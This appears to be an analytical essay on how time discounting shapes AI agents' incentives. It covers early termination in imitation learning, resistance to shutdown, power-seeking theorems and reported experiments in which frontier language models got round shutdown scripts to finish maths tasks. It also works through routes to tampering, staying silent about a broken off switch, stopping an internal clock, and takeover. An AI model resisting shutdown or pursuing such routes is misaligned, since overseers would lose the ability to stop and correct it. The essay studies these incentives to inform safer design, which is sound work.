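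A better documented case comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) examined methods that train a second network, the discriminator, to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's. The learner's reward for each action depends on D, the discriminator's estimate, between 0 and 1, of how likely the action is to be the expert's. One common formula for the reward is −log(1 − D), which is never negative. Another is log D, which is never positive. Both were meant to measure resemblance to the expert, but the first also gives the agent a reason to prolong the episode, and the second gives it a reason to end the episode early.

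With the positive formula, agents went round in loops and put off finishing. The negative formula penalizes every extra step, which undermines tasks where the agent is supposed to keep going. A third formula allows both signs, but it gives mostly negative rewards early in training, when the discriminator can easily tell the learner from the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents trained this way commonly end their episodes early to avoid further penalties instead of trying to imitate the expert.

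They also tested the effect of the reward's sign without any information from the expert. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so the agent received the same positive reward at every step. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to keep hopping, this agent still reached about a third of the expert's score.

In a small worked example in the same paper, the expert moves from a first position to a second, and then to a goal where the episode ends. The learner gets a reward of about 0.30 for the first move and 0.48 for the last. It can also go back from the second position to the first, for about 0, and collect the 0.30 again. At γ = 0.99, shuttling back and forth forever is worth about 15, while going straight to the goal is worth 0.77. Going straight to the goal is better only if γ is below about 0.73, and even an agent that impatient finishes to get the 0.48. If the last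 move gave no reward, the agent would keep shuttling at every discount factor.

Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by having the system also learn a reward for the state after the end. If that reward is r_a per step, ending is worth γr_a/(1 − γ) beyond the reward for the final move. They tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible, or push one block next to another. With the positive formula and no value for the end state, the agent failed completely despite 600 expert demonstrations. With the learned value, it soon imitated the human experts.

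*DERAIL* (2020) presents two diagnostic tests for this problem. In both, an agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third that ends the episode. The tests are identical except that every reward is +1 in one and −1 in the other. An algorithm with a built-in tendency to stop early does well when the rewards are −1 and badly when they are +1.

An agent that gains by stopping may also stop in the wrong way. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this tendency "termination bias", and finds that an imitation method with negative rewards fails to learn its task when an episode can end in several ways, only some of which may count as success. The paper adds that a learned reward for the end state doesn't solve this, because it doesn't separate good endings from bad ones. Similarly, if an agent is penalized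 for each step it runs and values being off at 0 whether or not it has finished, it may switch itself off partway through a difficult job as readily as after completing one.

Similar problems arise in training language models to act as agents. *RLVP* (2026) describes an "inaction trap" in which a designer penalises unproductive steps and the agent can most easily avoid the penalty by taking no steps. In its experiments, training with a penalty and no reward for the outcome reduced task success to zero in every run. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a countermeasure in which agents get 1 for success, 0 for running out of time, and −0.1 for quitting before they have made a minimum number of tool calls. The developers tuned that minimum to discourage agents from giving up before verifying their solutions.

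Per-step penalties can cause these early exits without any discounting. Discounting adds a tendency to put penalties off, as with the agent that had a mistake to report. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), a legged robot received a reward for being at its target at the end of each episode, and penalties throughout that were larger while it walked. It learned to wait until the last moment and then run. A per-step penalty can also shorten the work itself, as in the stopping rule with c. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) derives this for language models that reason step by step. If accuracy levels off only gradually, any fixed penalty per token (the small unit of text that a model produces) makes it best to stop before accuracy peaks.

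### When impatience changes the answer

The discount factor can change the agent's choice when staying on brings both losses and gains at different times. Suppose an agent has finished a job worth 100 to it but thinks there is a 1% chance that the job failed. It cares about the result itself, so looking up its score can't tell it what it wants to know. A check takes ten steps, and the agent loses 0.05 for each step it keeps running. If the check reveals a failure, the agent can fix it immediately and gain the full 100. If the check shows that the job succeeded, the agent has nothing more to gain and switches off.

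Before it starts, the agent values the check at

0.01 × 100 × γ^10 = γ^10,

and the running cost at

0.05 × (1 + γ + … + γ^9) = 0.05 × (1 − γ^10)/(1 − γ).

| Discount factor γ | Half-life | Value of checking | Running cost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 0.90 | 0.48 | stay on and check |
| 0.8 | 3.1 steps | 0.11 | 0.22 | switch off |

The two sides balance at a γ of about 0.89, or a half-life of about six steps. A less patient agent switches itself off without resolving the doubt. Impatience makes it prefer being off only when combined with the penalty for running. Without that penalty, checking is worth 0.11 at γ = 0.8 and switching off is worth 0, so the agent stays on. The same holds for any γ above 0, because γ^10 is then also above 0.

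The running cost also limits how often the agent checks. Suppose each check catches only nine errors in ten. At γ = 0.99, the first check is worth about 0.81 and costs 0.48, so the agent makes it. Its doubt then falls to about 0.1%, a second check is worth only about 0.08, and the agent switches off. With no running cost, it would go on checking for ever at any discount factor, as Salib's room-cleaning AI does. Discounting prevents this only while the agent still has something to deliver, because afterwards there is no large reward left for checking to delay.

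The value of the task affects whether the agent stays on, although it didn't affect when the agent delivered a single piece of work. If the task is worth 1,000,000 instead of 100 and the running cost is unchanged, the impatient agent (γ = 0.8) values the check at about 1,070 against a cost of 0.22, so it stays on. Because γ alone doesn't determine the result, a designer who wants the agent to switch off despite such doubts has to set the running cost according to the task's value.

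Impatience can also make an agent stay on. Suppose the reward comes first, so that the agent gets 1 point immediately for accepting a new job but then has to stay on for ever, losing 0.05 points per step. With γ = 0.99, the discounted losses total 4.95 points, so the agent refuses the job and switches off. With γ = 0.8, they total only 0.20, so it accepts, giving up its chance to switch off for a quick reward because it discounts most of the later losses to almost nothing.

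### A single payment or a reward for keeping things as they are

A robot could get 1 point when it puts a full cup of coffee on the table, or 1 point for every step during which a full cup stands there. Once the cup is in place, a robot with the first reward has collected everything it can from the task. A robot with the second can keep collecting. If its rewards stop when it switches off, it prefers to stay on at a discount factor of either γ = 0.99 or γ = 0.8, because staying on is worth 100 at the first and 5 at the second.

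The second robot might instead care about the cup whether or not it is on to see it. Switching off then no longer costs it the whole stream of rewards, since the cup may stay where it is. What it gives up is the chance to guard the cup. Suppose there is a 1% chance at each step that somebody takes an unguarded cup, and that the robot can prevent this by staying on. These are the values of the two choices before any running cost:

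| Discount factor γ | Stay on and guard | Switch off | Gain from guarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 50.3 | 49.7 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4.81 | 0.19 |

If there is no penalty for staying on, the robot guards the cup at both discount factors. A penalty of 0.05 per step adds up, after discounting, to 5 for the patient robot and 0.25 for the impatient one. The patient robot still guards the cup, but the impatient one switches off because the theft will probably come so late that, after discounting, preventing it is worth less than the penalty. If the chance of theft is 10% per step instead of 1%, guarding gains the impatient robot about 1.4 points, so it stays on too.

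## Does impatience weaken resistance to being switched off by others?

A robot that idles once the coffee is made does little harm by not switching itself off, provided that people can still switch it off when they want to. It becomes a problem if it would rather stop them, and its impatience affects how much it would give up to do so.

### What staying on is worth

Take an agent that receives a reward of 1 for every step it is on and 0 once it is off. After each step there is a chance h that people switch it off for good. The chance that it is still on after t steps is (1 − h)^t, so its expected discounted reward is

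1/(1 − γ(1 − h)) = 1/(1 − γ + γh).

If the agent could remove the risk, it would expect 1/(1 − γ). The most it would pay now to remove the risk is the difference:

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ + γh) = γh / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γh)).

For h = 0.01, a 1% chance per step, this gives:

| Discount factor γ | Half-life | Value with the risk | Value without it | Most it would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 50.3 | 100 | 49.7 |
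| 0.9 | 6.6 steps | 9.17 | 10 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 1 step | 1.98 | 2 | 0.02 |

The robot that guarded its cup faced the same calculation, with a thief in place of the people at the switch. The patient agent would give up about fifty steps' reward, and the most impatient one only a fiftieth of one step's reward. Impatience reduces this amount, but the formula stays positive whenever γ and h are above 0. If the agent can reduce the risk without giving up any reward, perhaps by not mentioning that its off switch is broken, it gains by doing so at both γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99.

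Resistance usually takes time, and impatience weakens it most when it does. Suppose the agent earns nothing while it works on disabling the switch, and people can still switch it off during that time. If the risk of being switched off is 1% per step, an agent with γ = 0.99 would spend up to 34 steps disabling the switch, while an agent with γ below about 0.91 wouldn't spend even one. A larger risk lowers that threshold, to about 0.76 at 50% per step.

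An agent would also give up more reward to avoid shutdown when it earns more per step. With γ = 0.5 and 1,000 per step, it would give up about 20 to remove the 1% risk. If resisting takes working time, larger rewards don't change whether resisting is worthwhile, because the lost time is worth more too. If resisting means giving up a fixed amount of reward, a valuable enough task can make it worthwhile for any agent with γ above 0.

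If an agent knows when people will switch it off, impatience delays its resistance. An agent with γ = 0.9 would give up only about 0.05 units of reward to cancel a shutdown fifty steps away, but up to 9 units with one step to go, because the loss is nearer. If the only effective defence takes forty steps of unrewarded work, this agent never builds it, because while there is still time, it discounts the loss from shutdown too heavily to justify the work. An agent with γ = 0.99 would build it.

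### Work that is nearly finished

An agent may have a single payment coming instead of a steady income. Say that it will receive 1 when it completes its task, and that there is a 50% chance that people will interrupt it first. If the payment is n steps away, removing the risk is worth 0.5γ^n:

| Steps until payment | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
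| 50 | 0.30 | 0.003 | almost 0 |

With fifty steps left, the agent with γ = 0.9 would give up less than a hundredth as much as the patient agent to avoid being switched off. With five steps left it would give up more than half as much, and with one step left nearly the same amount. An impatient agent therefore still resists being switched off when it has nearly finished its work.

People can sometimes avoid the conflict by waiting until the agent has received its reward before switching it off. Waiting doesn't help if they want to stop the agent because the task is going wrong. It also helps less when the agent has a queue of short tasks, because the agent is nearly always close to finishing one.

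### Would most goals favour staying on?

These calculations assume that the agent gains by being on. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) asked how often that would be true of an agent whose goal nobody knows. They used Markov decision processes, environments with a fixed list of states, a reward for each state, and rules for how actions lead from one state to another. In their model, shutdown has its own reward, which need not be 0.

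They take any assignment of rewards to states, shuffle it in every possible way, and count how many shuffled versions favour each action. They say an action tends to be optimal if at least as many versions favour it as favour the alternative.

A small example shows what γ does to the count. An agent must choose between switching off and entering a hall. It can stay in the hall for ever, or go on to any of eight rooms and stay there. Each of the ten states has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The probability that switching off is the best choice works out as

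0.5 − 0.4γ.

When γ is close to 0, only the next state matters, so the agent compares being off only with being in the hall, and half of random goals favour shutdown. The share falls to three in ten at γ = 0.5 and to one in ten when γ is close to 1. In that last case, only the state where the agent ends up matters, and being off is one of ten options. Impatience therefore makes a random goal more likely to favour shutdown, but the probability never exceeds one half.

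Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this for every discount factor from 0 to 1. If one action leaves open a copy of everything that another action allows, at least as many shuffled reward functions favour the first as the second. The hall meets this condition because staying there for ever copies being off for ever, and the rooms are additional options. Turner and colleagues describe the symmetries this theorem needs as hard to satisfy. For instance, if the agent had to cross a corridor before it could stay anywhere, no plan would copy the option of being off from the first step.

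Their broader result about shutdown doesn't need an exact copy, but they proved it only for γ = 1. There the agent maximises its average reward per step over an endless future, so rewards along the way don't count. For any given state, most reward functions then lead the agent to settle somewhere else, so most lead it to avoid shutdown if it has several other places to stay. They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, where moving into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while the other directions leave thousands of possible endings open. Most reward functions therefore make staying alive the better choice, even though few of them resemble the game's own score.

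An impatient agent may refuse a journey that a perfectly patient one would make. Suppose being off gives a reward of 0.5 per step and a room at the end of an unrewarded corridor gives 1 per step. If the corridor delays the first reward by n steps, the agent chooses the room only if γ^n is above 0.5, so the room must be less than one half-life away. At γ = 0.99 the agent will accept a delay of up to 68 steps, and at γ = 0.9 only up to six.

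Turner and colleagues partly answer how close to 1 γ has to be. They define an agent's power in a state as, roughly, the average reward it could get from there across many possible goals, and they prove that power changes continuously with γ. If one action brings strictly more power than another at γ = 1, it therefore also does so when γ is close enough to 1. This result doesn't show which action is optimal, and they left the link between power and optimal action to future work. They conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), adds methods for carrying incentives from one discount factor to another and extends the power-seeking results to many agents that don't choose optimally.

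### Goals learned in training

In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar applied this kind of counting to an agent that has learned its goal from training. In Thorstad's restatement of their argument, the agent meets a new situation in which it can shut itself down or carry on into other unfamiliar states. They assume the agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that would have made it perform optimally in training. If one of these functions favours shutdown, swapping its reward for being off with its reward for a state the agent can keep returning to gives a function that doesn't favour shutdown, provided γ is high enough. Each further state of this kind gives another such function, so the functions that favour shutdown become a small minority.

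The condition on γ matters when carrying on starts badly. Say that, after the swap, being off pays 0 and the other state pays 1 per step, but the agent must first go through ten steps that cost it 1 each. Carrying on is worth

(2γ^10 − 1)/(1 − γ),

which is positive only if γ is above about 0.933. At γ = 0.9 the agent still shuts itself down, and the swap has changed nothing.

Thorstad objects to the assumption that all the reward functions are equally likely, because it implies that an agent's training is no guide to what it will do in a new situation. He compares the agent to a person who finds an albino snake unattended. The person has never been in that position but has learned enough about theft to walk away, and the number of other things they could do with the snake doesn't make walking away less likely. He thinks a trained agent could likewise learn from similar cases that it should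 honour requests to shut down.

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the shuffling argument has a related weakness. An agent acts on the rewards it has, not on shuffled versions of them, so counting the versions is weak evidence of what it will do unless it could easily have ended up with one of the others. He also imagines replacing the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave, where it might count sheep. In the example with the hall, splitting the off state into 91 such states would give a very patient agent a 91% chance of preferring them. If that prediction is right, designers can easily make agents harmless. If it is wrong because a sensible agent would see that counting sheep is much like being off, the number of states was never good evidence about shutdown.

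This seems a strong objection to predicting behaviour from the counts, but it doesn't affect the price formula, which starts with an agent that gains by staying on.

### Patience and the price of a shutdown button

The theorem by Thornley that links patience to the shutdown button does not require a discounted sum. It assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent, that they depend only on how well it does at each step and when someone presses the button, and that they are complete. Completeness means that, given any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. (Thornley is exploring whether agents trained to break this last condition would leave the button alone. Such an agent would have no preference between some outcomes without being exactly indifferent, so slightly improving one of them need not make it prefer that one.)

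Consider a plan that brings the agent some reward at an early step and some more at a later one. Call it Run. A second plan, Press, is the same until just before the later reward, when someone presses the button. The agent counts as patient here if it would make one trade and refuse another:

- It would give up an amount e at the early step to gain k times as much at the later one.
- It would turn down an extra e at the early step if this cost it l times as much at the later one.

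By completeness, the agent likes Run at least as much as Press, or Press at least as much as Run, and in either case it will sacrifice e to influence whether the button is pressed. In the first case, it prefers Run with the first trade to plain Run, and therefore also to Press. So it will accept an early loss of e to keep the button from being pressed. In the second case, it prefers plain Run to Run with an extra e early and a larger loss later, and therefore also prefers Press to that trade. So it will forgo the extra e to have the button pressed.

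A more patient agent accepts trades with smaller values of k and l, so it will sacrifice more for a given later gain or loss. With a discounted sum and n steps between the two rewards, the first trade is worthwhile if k is greater than 1/γ^n, so the agent will give up anything less than γ^n G for a later gain of G. If the gain is ten steps away, this limit is 90% of G at γ = 0.99, 35% at γ = 0.9 and 0.1% at γ = 0.5.

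Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. He thinks even a low standard of usefulness requires it to prefer 101 facts at the next step to 50 now. With a discounted sum, this means γ must be above 50/101, or about 0.495. Suppose people will press the button after this step unless the agent spends the step preventing it. The agent can find 50 facts now and then be shut down, or find none now and 101 at the next step. Any agent that meets the standard will prevent the button press, at least if it is indifferent between shutting down at once and shutting down after one more empty step.

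The sacrifice in the theorem gets the agent a larger later reward as well as survival. If the agent is indifferent between Run and Press, it would give up nothing just to turn Press into Run. The theorem shows that an agent will accept sacrifices in plans that also affect the button, but working out how much it would give up just to stay on requires something like the formula at the start of this section.

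Thornley considers using time-discounted reward to train impatient agents, and calls the idea promising. But he worries that the patience that makes an agent useful also makes it willing to work to avoid being switched off. An agent that will work for ten unrewarded steps to get a result will also work for ten unrewarded steps to prevent its shutdown, if that saves an equally valuable result. An agent with no patience would only maximise its reward at the next step. Since a step may be as short as one action, he expects that such an agent would seem to us to be "flailing wildly".

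So impatience works as a safeguard only if tampering always requires the agent to give up more than it would be willing to. Thornley takes whether this holds to be the key question for this approach. Designers could try to make it hold by adding a penalty for tampering, and a smaller penalty is enough to deter an impatient agent. For example, if each step brings a reward of 1 and a 1% risk of shutdown, an immediate penalty of 1 deters an agent with γ = 0.9 but not one with γ = 0.99.

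The penalty has to come quickly to deter an impatient agent, though. If people discover the tampering twenty steps later and then impose a penalty of 100, an agent with γ = 0.99 discounts this to a loss of 82. That is more than the 50 it would gain, so it leaves the switch alone. An agent with γ = 0.5 discounts the same penalty to about 0.0001, which is less than the 0.02 it would gain, so it tampers.

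Training an agent to dislike tampering for its own sake would avoid this delay, but Thornley doubts anyone could be confident in the result. An agent that has learned not to block a person's path to the button might still talk the person out of pressing it, build a decoy, or get another system to interfere. Its dislike might also be strong enough to prevent tampering in training but too weak when it later finds an unusually good opportunity.

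### What a request can change

In Thornley's basic model, nobody asks the agent for anything before it decides what to do about the button. Thorstad thinks this leaves out the most important part. He gives the example of his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to stay on, but prefer to shut down if someone asks it to.

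A request could have this effect in two ways. First, it is evidence that something may be wrong, so an agent that cares about the consequences should expect worse results from carrying on. This is the idea behind cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent treats people's behaviour as information about a goal it is uncertain of. Second, the agent might also care about respecting people's wishes, and so see ignoring a request as worse than carrying on when nobody had asked it to stop.

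Impatience can weaken the first of these. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step, and an urgent request leads it to believe that carrying on has a 5% chance of causing a disaster fifty steps from now. The agent itself values the disaster at −10,000, so the expected loss before discounting is 500.

| Discount factor γ | Reward from staying on | Expected loss from the disaster | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
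| 0.99 | 100 | 303 | shut down |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.6 | stay on |

Both agents believe the warning and agree about how bad the disaster would be. The impatient one stays on because it gives little weight to a disaster so far away. If the disaster were five steps away, it would count the expected loss as 295 and comply. A safeguard that relies on an agent responding to reasons therefore works better for distant harms if the agent is patient.

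If the agent simply dislikes refusing a request, the penalty comes at the moment of refusal, so discounting doesn't shrink it. Thornley's argument that alignment could be hard gives some reason to doubt that agents will reliably have such a dislike. Thorstad answers that failing to do everything people want is very different from ignoring an emphatic warning of catastrophe. "My dog does not always do what I want," he writes, "but he will not eat me." They disagree about what training will make agents care about, and neither the theorems nor the value of γ can settle that.

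### Language models with a few problems left

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues report more than 100,000 trials testing whether thirteen large language models resist shutdown in the middle of a short task. Each model had a list of maths problems to solve and ran a command to get the next one. Partway through, it was told that running the command again would start a script that would shut it down. The researchers counted it as resisting if it still answered later problems, which it could do only by getting round the script.

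According to Thorstad's summary, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time when they had no instruction to allow it. When the user's message told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the instruction made clear that it should allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its task, and 2% when the instruction said that this should "take priority over literally any other instruction".

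Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it appeared in the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) than when it appeared in the user's message. They had not expected this, since developers use the system prompt to set the rules. In an earlier post about the experiment, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, the request ranged from a polite "please allow yourself to be shut down" to the same demand in capital letters. Clearer wording also reduced resistance there but did not always end it.

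In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda investigated whether the models were trying to survive or to finish the maths. They read the reasoning Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote as it worked, and concluded that it was making a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. When they stated in the prompt that complying with shutdown came first, the resistance disappeared. According to Thorstad, three leading models also stopped resisting when the researchers explained that they could comply by continuing to ask for the next problem. They complied even when told that the purpose of the shutdown was to wipe them out and replace them with a more capable system. A model protecting its long-term future should have resisted more when told this.

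The two teams' results differ slightly, since Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of trials under the strongest instruction, but both fit an agent that is trying to finish its task. They also support the worry about nearly finished work, because the models had only a few problems left and could get round the script with little effort. The models didn't need a distant goal to have a reason to resist. A commenter on *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* suggested that resisting to finish the current task is a "myopic precursor" of self-preservation, with no sharp line between them.

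Thorstad is right that the evidence is limited. It comes mainly from one kind of task, in which carrying on would have harmed nobody, and most of the resistance despite a clear instruction came from one model. The models named here also all date from 2025. Still, the high rate of resistance without such an instruction matters to anyone who hopes that short tasks will make agents easy to stop.

The experiment does not measure a discount rate, because an agent with γ = 0.9 resists as readily as one with γ = 0.99 when resistance has almost no downside and the reward is close. The models may not have been maximising any discounted sum, and the large effect of wording suggests that their behaviour depended heavily on which instruction they treated as more important.

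To estimate γ, an experimenter would have to make the agent give up reward to resist shutdown, and vary how much work was left. In the example with a single reward and a 50% risk, an agent might give up at most 0.475 with five steps to go and 0.30 with fifty. The second amount divided by the first is γ^45, so γ is about 0.99. If the two amounts were equal, the agent would not be discounting over that range, however short its tasks were.

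## Does discounting keep the agent's plans bounded in time and space?

An agent that blocks its off switch is protecting rewards it already expects. A more ambitious agent might try to seize factories, power stations and governments to produce far more of whatever it values. Such a takeover would probably need a lot of preparation, so an agent with a short enough discount half-life may not attempt it, even for an enormous reward.

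### The half-life proposal

A proposal on an AI safety forum makes this case with a paperclip maximiser, a stock example of an agent that values only paperclips. The agent could make a ten-minute phone call to start a scheme for taking over the world, which would give it octillions of paperclips half a year later. A patient agent would make the call. The proposal is to have the agent discount future reward with a half-life much shorter than a person's, so that it hardly cares about anything six months away and keeps making paperclips in the ordinary way. Developers could then test a prototype without endangering the world, and gradually lengthen the half-life as they became more confident that they had taught the agent not to kill anyone.

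This approach is attractive because it is meant to work even if the agent's goal is badly wrong. Nobody has to work out what people value and write it into the agent, because the agent leaves the world alone out of impatience. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives further reasons to expect short-term goals to help. An agent with a long horizon has more time to gain power and use it. It also has more reason to make short-term sacrifices, such as behaving well for months so that people will deploy it. An agent with short-term goals is more likely to give up power once it has finished using it.

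Impatient agents might even help people catch patient ones. *Scheming AIs* (2023) considers an agent that cares only about its reward in the current training episode, when no takeover will be feasible for at least six months. If the agent has evidence that other AIs are planning a takeover, and can get more reward in this episode by revealing that evidence, it has a reason to inform on them.

### A limit that grows with the logarithm of the prize

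Let the agent's ordinary work be worth 1 to it now, and let a takeover be worth G times as much but arrive after a time T. If the agent has to give up its ordinary work to attempt the takeover, and its half-life is H, it prefers the takeover only if

G × 2^(−T/H) > 1,

which means that

T < H log₂ G.

The agent therefore passes up any reward that takes more than log₂ G half-lives to arrive. The proposal estimates G at about 10^30, based on the roughly 6 × 10^27 grams of matter on Earth plus a couple of orders of magnitude for the benefit of being left undisturbed. Since 10^30 is close to 2^100, the limit is about 100 half-lives. An agent with a half-life of one second would ignore any takeover that took longer than 100 seconds.

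The estimate of G is very rough, but errors in it don't matter much. Making the prize a thousand times larger adds only about 10 half-lives to the limit, and squaring it to 10^60 raises the limit to about 200 half-lives. The agent's half-life matters far more. In the phone call example, an agent with a half-life of one day has to wait about 182 half-lives for the prize, so it values the prize at about 10^−25 times its ordinary payoff and doesn't make the call. With a half-life of two days, it values the prize at about 340 times its ordinary payoff, so it makes the call.

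The limit is longer if the agent can keep doing most of its ordinary work while it prepares. If preparing reduces its ordinary payoff by only a thousandth, it will wait about 10 half-lives longer, and if preparing doesn't reduce its payoff at all, there is no limit. The phone call takes ten minutes. An agent that receives reward at a steady rate and has a one-day half-life would lose about half a percent of its total payoff in that time. That raises its limit from 100 days to about 107, still well short of half a year.

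*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a stricter alternative, an agent that plans only N steps ahead each time it acts, even though it will go on acting forever. It gives no weight to rewards that arrive after those N steps, however large they are. The agent therefore never develops new capabilities that would be useful only later, which makes it easier for overseers to interpret what it is doing. Mistakes in its reward function about the far future also have no immediate effect on safety, and people could exploit its short-sightedness if they ever had to fight it.

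Within those N steps, however, the cut-off does nothing to make the agent impatient. If it doesn't also discount, it will wait almost the full N steps for a prize only slightly better than its ordinary payoff. A discounting agent waits at most one half-life for a prize twice as large as its ordinary payoff, but has no fixed date after which it ignores everything.

### Long shots

A takeover might fail. If it succeeds with probability p and otherwise brings nothing, the limit becomes

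T < H log₂(pG).

With a prize of 10^30, a 1% chance of success shortens the limit from about 100 half-lives to 93, and a one-in-a-million chance shortens it to 80. The agent rejects the attempt at even the shortest delay only if the chance of success is below 10^−30.

Failure is a better deterrent when the prize is much smaller. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an agent that can take over in a single step and always succeeds. Taking over protects it from shutdown but doesn't increase its reward per step. With γ = 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per step, as in the earlier example, staying under human control is worth about 50 steps' reward, while taking over is worth 99 minus whatever the agent loses in the fight. Even if it lost nothing, taking over would be worth only about twice as much as staying, so it would stop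 being worthwhile if its chance of success fell below about one half. A delay of about one half-life would have the same effect, even if the agent faced no risk of shutdown while it waited.

The agent may also be unsure how long a takeover would take. Suppose it thinks a takeover will almost certainly take 200 half-lives, but sees a one-in-a-million chance that it will take only 50. If the prize is 10^30 times the agent's ordinary reward, that small chance is still worth about 900 million times the ordinary reward, so the agent makes the attempt. Designers who rely on the limit therefore need the agent to be nearly certain that no fast route exists.

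*Continually-adjusted discounted preferences* gives a stranger example of a long shot. An agent discounts rewards by 10% a year from a fixed starting date and thinks there is a 0.1% chance that time travel is possible. After about seventy years, its current rewards count for about 0.1% as much as rewards at the start, so its best plan from then on is to look for a way back to the start and do its work there. With a half-life of one second, it would reach this point after about ten seconds.

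One commenter objected that 0.1% is far too high. But if the probability were 10^100 times smaller, the search would start only about 332 half-lives later. The post suggests regularly resetting the agent's utility function so that it gives little or no weight to the past, and capping how much utility the agent can get.

### Capping the prize

Capping the agent's utility makes the half-life proposal much stronger. One commenter suggested combining a short time frame with a utility function that stops rising at ten paperclips. If the agent's ordinary payoff is one paperclip, a takeover can be worth at most ten times as much, and the longest delay worth accepting falls from about 100 half-lives to log₂ 10, or about 3.3.

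The cap also makes uncertainty a real deterrent:

| Chance that the takeover succeeds | Longest wait, prize of 10^30 | Longest wait, prize capped at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 99.7 half-lives | 3.3 half-lives |
| 50% | 98.7 half-lives | 2.3 half-lives |
| 10% | 96.3 half-lives | none |
| One in a million | 79.7 half-lives | none |

These figures still depend on the agent having to give up its ordinary payoff to try for a larger prize, and on how large that payoff is compared with the cap. If the task is so hard that the agent expects only a hundredth of a paperclip from ordinary work, a cap of ten paperclips allows a prize a thousand times larger, and the limit returns to about 10 half-lives.

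A cap works best when ordinary work already gets the agent close to it. *Scheming AIs* points out that, for a limited task, an AI may find it fairly easy to get more than 99% of the available utility without destructive power-seeking. If ordinary work gets the agent 99%, a takeover can give it at most about 1.01 times as much utility. The agent would then wait at most 1.5% of a half-life for the takeover, which is less than two and a half hours if the half-life is a week.

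### Useful projects need a longer half-life

People will want AI systems to do work that takes longer than a few seconds. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* expects demand for systems that can run factories and companies, manage scientific experiments and pursue political outcomes. An agent that gives half weight to the end of a week-long project discounts with a half-life of a week. Without a cap, it may still favour a takeover that takes up to about 100 weeks, nearly two years.

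The designer can give the end of the project less weight, but this shortens the limit slowly:

| Weight on the end of a week-long project | Half-life | Limit, prize of 10^30 | Limit, prize capped at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 weeks | 656 weeks | 22 weeks |
| 0.5 | 1 week | 100 weeks | 3.3 weeks |
| 0.1 | 2.1 days | 30 weeks | 1 week |
| 0.01 | 1.1 days | 15 weeks | 3.5 days |

To bring the uncapped limit down to a week, the designer would have to give the end of the project a weight of 10^−30. The agent might still do the project if it had no better option, but it would usually stop improving its work almost as soon as it started.

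Good work requires patience, and the earlier stopping rule can be used to calculate how much. If an agent is writing a report whose quality approaches 1 in the way described there, and it chooses to deliver the report after a week, when the quality is 0.9, then the agent's discounting half-life must be about 2.7 weeks. Without a cap, the time limit on its takeover plans is then about 270 weeks, or more than five years.

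Whether this is safe depends on how quickly a takeover could happen. If every takeover takes at least six months, and attempting one requires giving up the whole ordinary payoff, the uncapped agent won't try if its half-life is below about 1.8 days. Capping the prize at ten times the ordinary payoff raises that limit to about 55 days. The cap therefore lets designers build an agent thirty times as patient, which could make it useful for a month's work instead of a day's.

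Designers could instead divide a long project into short tasks. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* notes that short-sighted systems can carry out parts of a larger project, and can even draw up long-term plans, while people stay involved. But it also says competition will probably push companies to automate more of the project. *Scheming AIs* similarly notes that limiting an agent to the current training episode is less reassuring if episodes are long, and that developers who want AI to do long tasks may train it on very long ones.

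The agent also has to measure time correctly. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* mentions that an AI could stop and restart its internal clock. Suppose the paperclip maximiser discounts by its own clock and can hand its scheme to other people or programs. It could make the phone call, stop the clock for six months and restart it when the paperclips arrived. By that clock, the paperclips would have arrived within minutes.

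Even if discounting limits an agent's plans, the agent may still want power, but of a different kind. Turner suggests that less patient agents might gather power they can use soon, while very patient ones might gather power for the long term. In one of his models, actions have deterministic outcomes and each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. When γ is 0, an agent in this model gains the most power by moving to the state with the most possible next states. An impatient agent may ignore a plan to control an industry in ten years and still want passwords that would give it more options this afternoon.

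### How far can an impatient agent reach?

Time limits space because matter further away takes longer to reach. Suppose that an agent spreads out from one point at a constant speed v through evenly distributed matter. After a time t, it has reached a sphere of radius vt, with a volume of (4/3)π(vt)³. Let ρ be the reward available per unit of volume, and suppose that each unit of matter pays once, at the moment the agent reaches it. The agent collects reward at the rate 4πρv³t², so its discounted total is

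∫ 4πρv³t² e^(−rt) dt from 0 to infinity = 8πρv³/r³.

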